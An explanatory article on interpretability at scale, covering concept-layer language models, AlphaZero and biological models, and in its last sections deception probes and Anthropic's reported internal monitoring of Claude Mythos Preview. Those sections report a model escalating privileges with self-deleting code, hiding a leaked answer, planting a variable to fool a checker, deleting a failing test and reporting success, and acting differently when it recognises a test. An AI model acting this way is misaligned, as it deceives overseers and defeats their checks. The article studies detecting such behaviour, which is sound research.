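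The researchers had a language model tag 44 million passages, then grouped the tags into concepts and had the model name each concept. A smaller model then labelled the training text with these concepts. Steerling's training objective penalises errors in detecting a passage's labelled concepts. Two further penalties push the unlabelled concepts to capture what the labelled ones miss, without duplicating them.

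The researchers compared models with and without the concept layer in two families, autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. The compute budgets covered three orders of magnitude, and at each budget they trained models of several sizes to find the best size.

For autoregressive models, the best loss fell roughly as C^−0.060 without the concept layer and C^−0.070 with it, where C is compute. For diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 without the layer and −0.072 with it. These exponents imply that a thousandfold increase in compute reduces the ratio of loss with the layer to loss without it by about 7% for autoregressive models and 12% for diffusion models.

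The list of concepts is the same length in every model, so the concept layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but only 4% in one with an 8-billion-parameter backbone. Small readable models therefore start with a handicap that shrinks as they grow, which doesn't mean that they would eventually overtake ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues describe the penalty for readability as a small, fixed offset. Whatever its exact size, the penalty should have grown with scale if more capable models had to be harder to read, and it showed no sign of doing so.

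They then fitted a formula to the small diffusion models with the concept layer,

L = L∞ + A/P^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is the loss that no amount of scale can remove. They used it to forecast the loss of Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The forecast was 2.61 nats per token (surprisal measured with natural logarithms), and the result was 2.72. A simpler formula without L∞ missed by 0.47.

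The difference of 0.11 nats is between Steerling's loss and the loss forecast for Steerling, so it doesn't show how much readability raises the loss compared with an ordinary model. The difference is also larger than it looks. The researchers estimated L∞, the loss that would remain however far the model was scaled, at about 1.94 nats, with wide uncertainty. More scale could therefore remove only 0.67 nats of the forecast loss, and Steerling missed the forecast by about a sixth of that.

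Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the averages for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differed in training data and methods, so this comparison can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance either.

The researchers also tried removing ε, which forces every prediction to pass through the concepts. The model lost enough capability that they put ε back. Good performance depended on leaving the model an unlabelled channel, as it did with the normalisation step in the softmax models.

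### What the four metrics measure

Madsen and colleagues tracked four measures of interpretability, all of which improved with compute in both families. They conclude that their models become easier to understand as they scale. The table compares forecasts based on compute with Steerling's results.

| Metric | What it measures | Better if | Forecast | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Errors in detecting labelled concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
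| Independence loss | Overlap between labelled and unlabelled parts | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Share of a token's score that comes from concepts, not the remainder | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | How well a concept's label matches the tokens it promotes, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The trends are noisier than they look in the table. Compute explained between about half and three quarters of the variation in each metric. A second formula, based on parameters and tokens, fitted the small models better but forecast an independence loss of 0.62, so Steerling did better than one forecast and much worse than the other. Independence loss also rose sharply in the last third of Steerling's main training run, which the researchers attribute partly to masking too much of the text.

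The larger problem is that a model could improve on these metrics without people understanding it better. Concept contribution counts both labelled and unlabelled concepts. If labelled concepts supply 1 point of a token's 10-point score, unlabelled concepts supply 8 and the remainder supplies 1, the metric is 0.9, but people have labels for only a tenth of the score.

Concept loss is hard to interpret because almost all concepts are absent from any given passage. In a test on held-out text, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each passage. If eight of 33,732 concepts are present, a detector that gives every concept the same tiny probability has a loss of about 0.002. Steerling's published loss also rounds to 0.002. Steerling may still detect concepts well, but its low loss isn't evidence that it does.

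Concept alignment comes closest to testing meaning, but a language model assigns the score based only on the tokens that a concept promotes. In the researchers' own example, a concept could promote sports words and also carry hidden information about gender, so its label would be correct but incomplete.

In a separate study of the labels, nine participants looked at lists of words typical of passages with a given label, and they said in 55% of their responses that the words formed a recognisable concept. In a second round, eight participants rated how well different labels fitted such lists, giving the language model's labels an average of 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by other people 3.50. So people can understand many of the labels, but the participants judged only word lists drawn from text and did not examine what makes a concept active inside Steerling.

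A better test is to change a concept inside the model and check the output. When the researchers added concepts' directions to a late version of the model from its main training run, a language model scored the concepts' presence in the output at 1.07 out of 2, up from 0.03 without the change. Asking for the concept in the prompt gave 0.91. This shows that many labels match what the directions do. But the change made the text less fluent, and roughly a third of concepts never activated, however strongly the researchers applied their directions.

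Guide Labs built the model, chose the metrics and ran the tests, so independent researchers still need to check the results. They could ask people to predict when a concept will be active in Steerling and when an SAE feature will be active in an ordinary model of the same size, then compare how accurate the predictions are. The four metrics can't be used for that comparison because an ordinary model has no concept layer to score.

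### Why this doesn't make ordinary models readable

How much a developer must give up to make a model readable depends heavily on how much of the model they want to read. Steerling's concept layer requires giving up little, but it describes only the last step before the output. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim people can understand every neuron or attention head. Someone could see that a concept for state capitals contributed to the answer "Austin" without learning how the earlier layers got from Dallas to Texas. Weight sparsity exposes those intermediate steps, but it requires giving up too much to be used in frontier models.

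The experiments are therefore evidence against the strongest claim, that any gain in readability must reduce performance more as models grow. They don't show whether all of a highly capable model's computations could be readable. The softmax results are a reason for caution, because the performance loss without normalisation grew with model size and the gain in readable neurons shrank in the largest model.

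They also don't show that today's frontier models are readable, only that developers could build readable models. If a readable network and an unreadable one can perform equally well, training that rewards only performance does not reward the readable one more.

Researchers can apply these methods to an ordinary model by training a sparse model alongside it. Gao and colleagues did this with a small dense model, using learned maps called bridges to translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They suggest building such sparse models for frontier systems on narrow subjects, such as deception, to limit the compute needed.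 But they acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case even a sparse copy would be too complicated to read.

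## Protein, genome and chess models, where human concepts run out

Researchers have studied models that outperform people at chess or at predicting some properties of proteins and DNA to find out whether capable models develop concepts that people lack. Researchers can check their interpretations of these models by playing out a chess position or testing a protein in a laboratory.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

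By 2021, researchers had found human concepts in many networks, but those networks had learned from photographs or text that people made and weren't better than people at their tasks. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) pointed out that either fact might explain why the concepts were there. They studied AlphaZero because it learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human.

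AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the game's result. The search program uses the network to explore how the game might continue. McGrath and colleagues examined only the network.

In the version published in 2022, the researchers used linear probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote formulas for things like king safety. The researchers defined 116 others, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others, repeating this for every layer and for many stages of AlphaZero's training. They also tried to predict each concept from the raw board and from a network with random weights, to tell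 what training had added.

Probes could predict many of the concepts well, though rarely perfectly. Their accuracy often stayed low until about 32,000 training steps, then rose quickly. Across the network's 20 layers, accuracy usually levelled off about halfway through. The researchers also estimated how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's prediction of the result. These values settled close to the ones in chess books, where a queen is worth about nine pawns.

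When the researchers retrained AlphaZero from a different starting point, its concepts developed in much the same way, but its choice of moves was less consistent. In one well-known opening, two training runs gave a particular reply a probability of about 90%, and two others gave it less than 10%. Runs that play differently can therefore develop similar concepts, which fits the idea that the game itself favours certain concepts.

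But for a few concepts, the match got worse as AlphaZero became stronger. Probes became better at predicting Stockfish's score for threats, then worse. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's score for material (the value of each side's pieces) also became harder to predict from the later layers. These declines resemble the final downward slope of Olah's curve, but they may have other causes. Stockfish's formulas only approximate what chess players mean by "threats" and "material", so AlphaZero may have developed a better concept of a threat that a grandmaster would still recognise. The later layers may also drop information once the network has used it.

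Some mismatches have a simple explanation. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's overall score. In 12 of these, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to anticipate the outcome. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to, because its search continues until the exchange is over.

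The researchers also split AlphaZero's activations into components without human labels. Most of the components in the later layers remain unexplained. Human concepts therefore describe the first half of the network much better than the second half, where AlphaZero chooses a move. Even in the first half, AlphaZero may not use every concept a probe can detect.

### Extracting concepts that people may lack

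In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players don't already have. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one moderately stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Any concept behind the stronger version's choice had probably developed late in training.

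For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a vector v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the network's activation vector on the preferred line and z⁻ is its activation vector on a rejected one. Suppose three neurons have activations of (4, 2, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 2, 3) on the rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives 4 and 1, so it separates the two lines using a single neuron. Since many vectors can separate one pair of lines, the researchers used several rejected lines that branched off at different moves. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something.

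In the study's 2023 preprint, the researchers checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. The resulting vectors ranked new examples correctly 99% of the time for concepts describing which pieces were on the board, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Strengthening a strategic theme's vector could also help the network solve puzzles on that theme.

A vector can still separate the lines in one position without representing anything general. To test for this, the researchers collected other positions, called prototypes, where the same vector separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, the student, to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Before training, the student had to be weak on the concept, choosing the same move as the final version on fewer than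 20% of the prototypes. The researchers kept a concept only if the student learned more from its prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then filtered the rest for novelty. They tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the main directions in the network's activations, first using AlphaZero's own games and then using human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 would pass both tests.

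The teachability test reveals little about the concepts it removed. Many of them probably fitted only one position, but the test would also remove real concepts that are too complicated to learn from a small set of examples. Such concepts would make a superhuman model hard to read. So even if people could learn every concept that passed, the 97.6% that were removed might include some they can't learn. The method would also miss any concept that isn't a single direction in the network's activations.

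The novelty test compares 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, so a concept could pass as new because people rarely play positions that need it, even if they understand it. As broader evidence for new concepts, the study found that activations from AlphaZero's games had about 5% more independent directions in one late layer than those from human games. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack, but a direction is not necessarily a concept.

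### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues taught the surviving concepts to four current or former world chess champions. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

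| Player | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With eight gains, two losses and a total increase of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies.

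It is harder to tell what the players learned. They may have worked out that the puzzles had surprising answers and started looking for unnatural moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think players this strong are less prone to it. There was no control group of players who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, although the researchers used that comparison to test the student network. The results therefore don't show whether the players learned a concept or just got used to AlphaZero's style.

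One player improved from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on a concept that Schut and colleagues describe in detail. In one of these puzzles, the player moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, which tempts Black to attack it with a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the player had chosen. The pawn move weakens Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move.

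The researchers describe the concept as using an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and limit the opponent's plans. They admit that this description may be incomplete and that it isn't obvious what the concept's puzzles have in common. So the player may have learned to use a concept that nobody can state precisely. This supports Olah's hope that people can learn some superhuman concepts with effort. But someone inspecting a model for safety would usually need to say what a part of the network represents, and a person can learn to choose the right move without being able to do that.

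### Protein features and a fixed list of labels

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict amino acids from the rest of the chain. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on one such model, ESM-2. Few people can tell what a string of amino acids does by looking at it, so the researchers compared the SAE features with 433 concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs, from Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists have marked the known parts of proteins.

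They counted a feature as matching a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. F1 combines precision (P), the share of a feature's activity that falls on the concept, with recall (R), the share of the concept that the feature finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The result depends heavily on how researchers measure recall. One feature is active on two amino acids in every tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is 1, but its recall is only 0.011 if recall means the share of amino acids it finds, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted the share of domains in which the feature finds anything, which raises recall and F1 to 1. This is reasonable for finding specialised features, but the label "tyrosine recombinase" then covers far more than the feature detects.

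In each layer, at most 46 neurons matched a concept, compared with up to 2,548 SAE features. The gap is smaller as a proportion, since each layer has 320 neurons and more than 10,000 features. In the best layers, about 14% of neurons and 25% of features had matches. The variety of concepts is better evidence that SAEs helped, because neurons matched just 15 different concepts and features matched up to 143. Even so, about two thirds of the 433 concepts had no matching feature. These results come from one version of ESM-2, with 8 million parameters, so they can't show how readability changes with size.

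Simon and Zou also trained SAEs on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. Hundreds of the resulting features matched single amino acids, but none matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Matching features to biological concepts is therefore a stricter test than the interpretability scores Heap and colleagues examined, because language models with random weights could also do well on those scores.

A match can still give the wrong label. Three features with similar directions all matched the beta barrel (a barrel-shaped structure) of one family of proteins, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first detects that family's barrels, but the other two respond to beta barrels generally. Relying on the F1 threshold of 0.5 would mean giving all three the same label, which is too specific for the last two.

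Across the layers, fewer than 20% of features matched any Swiss-Prot concept. Some of the unmatched features still correspond to concepts biologists already have. One group, for example, was activated by glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Simon and Zou also had a language model write descriptions of features and tested whether the descriptions predicted how strongly each feature would respond to other proteins.

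Biologists' lists of labels are far from complete. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, one widely used database of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025, because identifying each one takes a lot of laboratory work. If a feature is active on an unmarked site, the database could be wrong rather than the feature. Simon and Zou use such cases to suggest missing annotations.

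*PLM-eXplain* splits a protein model's activations into two parts. The first represents properties that people defined in advance, and the second holds the remaining information. Classifiers using both parts were highly accurate on three tasks. Researchers could remove the second part and measure the drop in accuracy to see how much a model depends on information outside the human-defined properties. A larger drop in more capable models would support the argument that they outgrow human concepts.

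### Features in DNA models

Evo 2 is a much larger biological model, with versions of 7 and 40 billion parameters. It learned from about 9 trillion DNA letters from all domains of life. Goodfire and Evo 2's developer, the Arc Institute, trained SAEs on one of the model's layers and found features for the boundaries between exons and introns (the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and those it cuts out), for sites where proteins bind to DNA, and for viral DNA embedded in bacterial genomes.

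To check the features, the researchers compared them with known annotations. The Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* shows features, ranked by F1, on 100 bacterial genomes, and many have very high scores. The researchers could also change features to make the model generate particular kinds of DNA. But they largely started from known concepts and looked for features that distinguish sequences with and without each one. This is a good way to find out whether Evo 2 represents something biologists know about, but it can't show what share of the model's features people can understand, because it never picks out the features that match no known concept.

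The preprint of *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* claims that the model "autonomously learns" biological features. In the published version, Brixi and colleagues (2026) make the more cautious claim that the model learns representations "associated with" them, which is closer to what a high F1 score can establish. *Hidden State Genomics* (2026) trained SAEs on all 24 layers of another DNA model because benchmark results had raised doubts about what such models encode.

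People can also use Evo 2's features to explain individual predictions. Goodfire trained small classifiers on Evo 2's activations to predict whether a genetic variant causes disease, then explained each prediction by the biological features that the variant disrupts. A doctor can compare such an explanation with what is known about the gene, which is much harder with a probability alone.

### A biomarker for Alzheimer's disease

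In a 2026 study of Alzheimer's disease, Goodfire tried to learn something new from Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente. According to GEN, Pleiades has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human genetic and epigenetic data. Epigenetic data include chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active. Pleiades can detect signs of Alzheimer's in the fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood.

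The researchers used probes and SAEs to find out what Pleiades relied on, and the strongest signals were related to fragment length. They then trained a simple classifier on fragment length alone. Goodfire reports an AUROC of 0.78 for this classifier, meaning it scores a random patient higher than a random person without the disease 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Pleiades scored about 82%. Fragment length may therefore account for much of what Pleiades detects, although two classifiers can reach similar scores in different ways.

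The explanation needed no new concept, because anyone can understand the length of a fragment, but the connection between fragment length and Alzheimer's may be new. The model was useful because it revealed a familiar property where researchers hadn't thought to look.

Fragment length may not be a reliable sign of Alzheimer's. Goodfire lists limited data, confounding factors and uncertainty about whether the results apply to new patients among the project's difficulties. For instance, if one clinic stored its blood samples longer than another and also had more Alzheimer's patients, fragment length could reflect the clinic's storage time rather than the disease. Goodfire ran a pilot study of how robust the signal is, but a diagnostic test would need much larger trials.

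### Telling noise and artefacts from discoveries

In all these studies, a feature is easiest to accept as readable when it matches an existing label. A feature that matches no label could be noise from the SAE, an artefact of the data or a real pattern that nobody has named, and looking at more examples often isn't enough to tell which.

*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) applied an SAE to a model that predicts the temperature at which nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, lose their shape. Some features linked to high stability corresponded to known causes, such as chemical bonds that hold the protein together. Others corresponded to amino acids that nobody had previously identified as stabilising.

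If one of these unfamiliar features is noise, it should often disappear when researchers retrain the SAE from a different starting point, and changing it should have little consistent effect on the model's predictions. But a feature can pass both tests and still be an artefact. For example, if most of the stable nanobodies in the data came from one laboratory that used the same starting sequence, the feature might just detect that sequence. It would reappear each time the SAE was retrained, and suppressing it would lower the predicted temperature because the model relies on it.

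To rule this out, researchers would have to make the nanobody with and without the suspected amino acid and measure the temperature at which each version loses its shape. If replacing the amino acid lowers that temperature by five degrees, the feature points to a real cause. The laboratory experiment is needed because intervening on the model shows only what the model uses, not whether it is right about nanobodies.

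The intervention matters more to someone who wants to understand the model. Saying that a feature detects one laboratory's sequence can be a correct description of part of the model, even though the feature is bad biology. Correlations alone can't establish that such a description is correct. *From conservation scores to language models* (2026), a review of models for interpreting genetic variants, reports that up to 63% of strong attention links in protein models connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review adds that this doesn't prove the models rely on structure to make their predictions.

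Teaching a concept can show whether people can learn it, but not whether it is true. For example, a student could learn to recognise the laboratory's sequence. In chess, it is easier to test both because a strong engine can check whether the recommended move works.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers should invent words for real features that no existing word fits. They start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and treat interpretability as a problem of communication between the two. They think a good new word is general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information. Kim also worked on both AlphaZero studies.

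They demonstrated the idea with two new words for language models, one that controls the length of a model's answers and one that makes the answers more varied. People already had both concepts, so the experiments show people giving a concept to a machine. Reading a superhuman model would require people to learn concepts from the machine, and the experiments don't show that they can do this with new words.

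A new word is also useless until someone knows what it refers to. People could explain InceptionV1's texture-boundary detectors in familiar terms, so a name would only save time. Schut and colleagues had no such explanation for AlphaZero's concepts, so they taught the concepts through examples. They suggest that a truly new concept might need a new term, because any description in existing words will make it sound like something people already know.

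The number of new words needed could also become a problem. The six SAEs for the small version of ESM-2 have more than 60,000 features in total. If 80% match no Swiss-Prot concept, that leaves about 50,000 without a label from that list. Many will be variants of one another or have ordinary biological names, as the glycosyltransferase features did. But even if only one in ten needed a new word, a biologist would have to learn 5,000 words for one small model.

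### How far language models are similar

Language models learn from human text, so people already have words for much of what they represent. Goodfire notes that people can read a text model's output, whereas a genomic model's inputs and internal representations are both harder to interpret directly. AlphaZero developed many human concepts without any human data, but human data probably helps. This advantage may shrink when developers train language models further by trial and error, for example on mathematics problems, if they reward only the answer, whether or not the model reached it as a person would.

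It is also easier to notice in biology when a feature matches no human concept. Simon and Zou compared features with a fixed list of concepts, so they could see which ones had no match. Someone labelling a feature in a language model usually has no such list and can write any description. That is one reason not to compare the 20% of protein features that matched a label with Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neuron poles in a language model have one main job. If researchers had to choose labels for those neuron poles from 433 concepts set in advance, far fewer would get a label.

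Checking an unfamiliar feature in a language model is harder. Researchers can intervene on the feature to see how the output changes, but they often have no equivalent of a winning position or a melting temperature to test whether it tracks something real. They could still test whether people can learn to recognize it. One group would study passages that activate the feature, then try to pick out new ones, and a control group would take the same test after studying passages for unrelated features. If the first group did clearly better, they would have learned something specific to that feature, even if they couldn't describe it.

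## Reading signs of deception in frontier models

If deception leaves a recognisable trace in a model's activations, researchers might be able to detect it even in a model they mostly can't read. The trace would have to differ from that of an ordinary error, since a model that has learned the wrong capital for Australia isn't being deceptive when it gives that answer. So researchers look for cases where a model represents the truth, or its own breach of a rule, while its output hides it.

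Developers also read the reasoning that models write before they answer. This reasoning is text rather than part of the model's internals, and it can leave things out. OpenAI reports that it is harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra.

### Probes for truth and deception

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found a direction in language models' activations that separates true statements from false ones, and it was clearer in larger models. This is encouraging, but detecting false statements is not enough to detect deception, because a model writing a story about a liar will produce false statements without deceiving the reader. To train a probe for deception, researchers need examples of the model itself deceiving someone. They can get these by using the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, to tell the model to deceive.

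*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) suggests that whether deception is harder to read in larger models depends partly on how the probes are trained. The paper compares probes on models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. With standard training data, the probes' robustness score rose from 0.652 on the smallest model to 0.759 on the next, then fell to 0.609 and 0.485 on the two largest. When the researchers trained probes on responses in more varied styles and tested them on new styles, the AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.979 for the model with 4 billion parameters and 0.983 for the one with 27 billion.

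The paper attributes the decline to larger models being better at following instructions, which led standard probes to rely on narrow stylistic cues. When the probes were trained on better data, they worked as well on the largest model as on the smaller one, so the apparent trend came from the probes' training data rather than the models.

Even the improved probes may detect instructions to deceive rather than deception itself, because they responded to prompts containing such instructions whether or not the model's answer was deceptive. For example, if a model told to lie about Australia's capital answered "Canberra" anyway, a probe might still flag the answer. The paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned either a general sign of deception or a more reliable sign of this kind of prompt. To find out which, researchers would need examples of models deceiving people without being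 told to.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes effectively detect sabotage and catch deception that a model doesn't put into words. It compares four probe designs, the simplest of which is a linear probe that reads one layer at one token. The second reads the same activations through a small network with 256 hidden units. The other two read many tokens and layers together, and the most powerful is a small transformer.

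A more powerful probe may catch more deception, but its success is weaker evidence that the model is easy to read. For an activation vector of 5,000 numbers, a linear probe has about 5,000 weights, while a probe with one hidden layer of 256 units has about 1.3 million. The larger probe could detect deception by combining information that the model never combined. It would still be useful for flagging deception, but its success wouldn't show that the model has a simple representation of deception.

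"Telling FIBS" also includes a baseline that doesn't use the model's internals. After a response, the researchers ask the model a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtract the log-probability of "Yes" from that of "No". Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 20% after one response and 1% after another, and "Yes" the rest. It would probably answer "Yes" both times, but the scores would be −1.4 and −4.6, so the first response would look more suspicious. A probe has to detect deception better than this score does to show that reading activations adds anything to asking the model.

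### What Anthropic found inside Claude Mythos Preview

Developers can apply these methods to models that outsiders can't inspect. They publish some of the results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most advanced model, Anthropic describes using an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It also used an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of Mythos Preview trained to describe in words the activations at a single token.

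The verbalizer's descriptions are easy to read but can include invented details. Anthropic treats a concept as solidly established only if it appears consistently in the descriptions, especially across several tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method of this kind that needs no labelled examples.

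Anthropic used the SAE to monitor transcripts from the model's training. The researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), and flagged any transcript in which one of these features was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those where the feature was active for an innocent reason, such as the model reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

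The monitoring found real misbehaviour. In one transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" became active while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on, which it eventually found. But the method depends on a list of concepts. Although the researchers added features they noticed along the way, they could still miss a form of deception that nobody had thought to list or that the SAE had no feature for.

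In rare cases, early versions of the model broke a rule and then hid it. One version lacked permission to edit certain files, so it inserted code into a configuration file that would run with greater privileges. It designed the code to delete itself afterwards and explained in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. The explanation was plausible, but features for strategic manipulation were active during the clean-up, and the verbalizer described it as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

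In another case, the researchers had told the model not to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests the breach was accidental. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked number and widened its margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspicious.

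In both cases, a careful reader of the transcript could have noticed something wrong. The model called its first plan "sneaky", and in the second case it wrote out its reasoning about how wide to make the margin. The internal evidence was most useful for judging intent, because it helped distinguish an accidental search from a deliberate cover-up.

The internals revealed more when the text contained no such clues. In one training task, the model had to avoid macros, a kind of automated script. It used them anyway and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used", set to "True". The model wrote nothing about how anyone would check its work, but the verbalizer described the variable as a trick to mislead a checker.

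### Where the readings disagree

The SAE and the verbalizer sometimes suggested different motives. In one coding session, a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from putting a dangerous permission setting in a script. The model agreed with the filter, then planned to leave a place in the script where the user could add the setting. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned none of these. But according to the verbalizer, the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the evasion of a check, not a belief that evading it was wrong. Someone with only the feature labels could easily have concluded that the model was knowingly deceptive.

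A correct label can also give the wrong idea of what a feature does. One feature was active on unsafe and risky code, including in a session where the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model searched for credentials less often and did the task by ordinary means. When they strengthened it, the model also searched less often, but because it refused to continue. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its wrongness, so a weak activation can prompt the action while a strong one triggers a refusal. A monitor that treats higher activation as greater danger would sometimes rate a refusal as more dangerous than the risky action itself.

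The researchers struggled to explain how the model came to behave this way. They compared it with the version from before post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, and found that cheating on tasks and acting without permission had increased, while deception had declined modestly. But they couldn't trace these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training. They had more success searching the training data for examples that had rewarded the behaviour.

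These findings show that some safety-relevant states can be read in a very capable model at least some of the time, but not whether such states become harder to read as models grow more capable. Anthropic had not run this monitoring at such a scale before, so it had no comparable results for weaker models, and it doubted that most of the problems were unique to Mythos Preview. The examples also include only what the tools detected, and many come from early versions of the model.

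### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test could behave well only because it is being tested. Anthropic therefore looked for signs of this recognition during its automated behavioural audits, in which an AI investigator puts the model through simulated scenarios. After excluding scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring, the researchers applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns and checked whether the verbalizer's description referred to an evaluation.

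Of the turns examined, 83.0% showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested, 9.4% showed ambiguous signs and 7.6% showed awareness. In most of the turns that showed awareness, the model never mentioned the test. In one scenario, it refused to help buy highly enriched uranium on a hidden online market and reasoned about nuclear proliferation as if the request were real, but the verbalizer described the conversation as a safety evaluation.

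The verbalizer might have produced such descriptions for any conversation, so the researchers also applied it to about 2,700 turns from Anthropic employees' real coding sessions. Its descriptions mentioned awareness of being tested in only seven, or about 0.3%. This is a useful control, but ordinary coding is very different from buying uranium, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in real high-stakes conversations. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so given activations that represent uranium and a hidden market, it might infer that the scene is a test even if the model it was reading had not.

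A second method gave only limited support. The researchers built a probe from the average difference in activations between prompts that announced a test and similar prompts that didn't. Its results were noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's. Anthropic has more confidence in the transcripts that both methods clearly flagged. But if the two methods disagree about most cases, neither gives a reliable estimate of how common the awareness is.

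To find out whether the awareness affects behaviour, the researchers suppressed it in an early version of the model. They used one direction for recognising a test, one for being monitored, and one for behaving differently when observed, and subtracted each at about the greatest strength that didn't spoil the model's output. As a control, they did the same with unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

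When researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, its misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because it became more willing to help people misuse it. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on representing the situation as a test. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and even with the suppression, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it. The true effect of the awareness could be larger, since the researchers can't be sure they removed all of it.

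Mythos Preview also sometimes internally represented that it was being graded. In one training task, it deleted a test file that its changes had broken, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Its text never referred to grading, but the verbalizer described thoughts about a grader on roughly 10% of tokens. The SAE had active features for deliberate rule-breaking but none for a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the SAE may have been too small to learn the feature. If so, the coverage problem affected a state that matters for safety. Someone relying on the SAE alone would have seen the rule-breaking but missed the apparent concern with the grader. The researchers didn't test whether this concern caused the model to delete the file.

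Later models show similar signs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and internally represents them as transgressive as it takes them. Like Claude Opus 4.8, it has significant awareness of tests and graders, which it does not always put into words.

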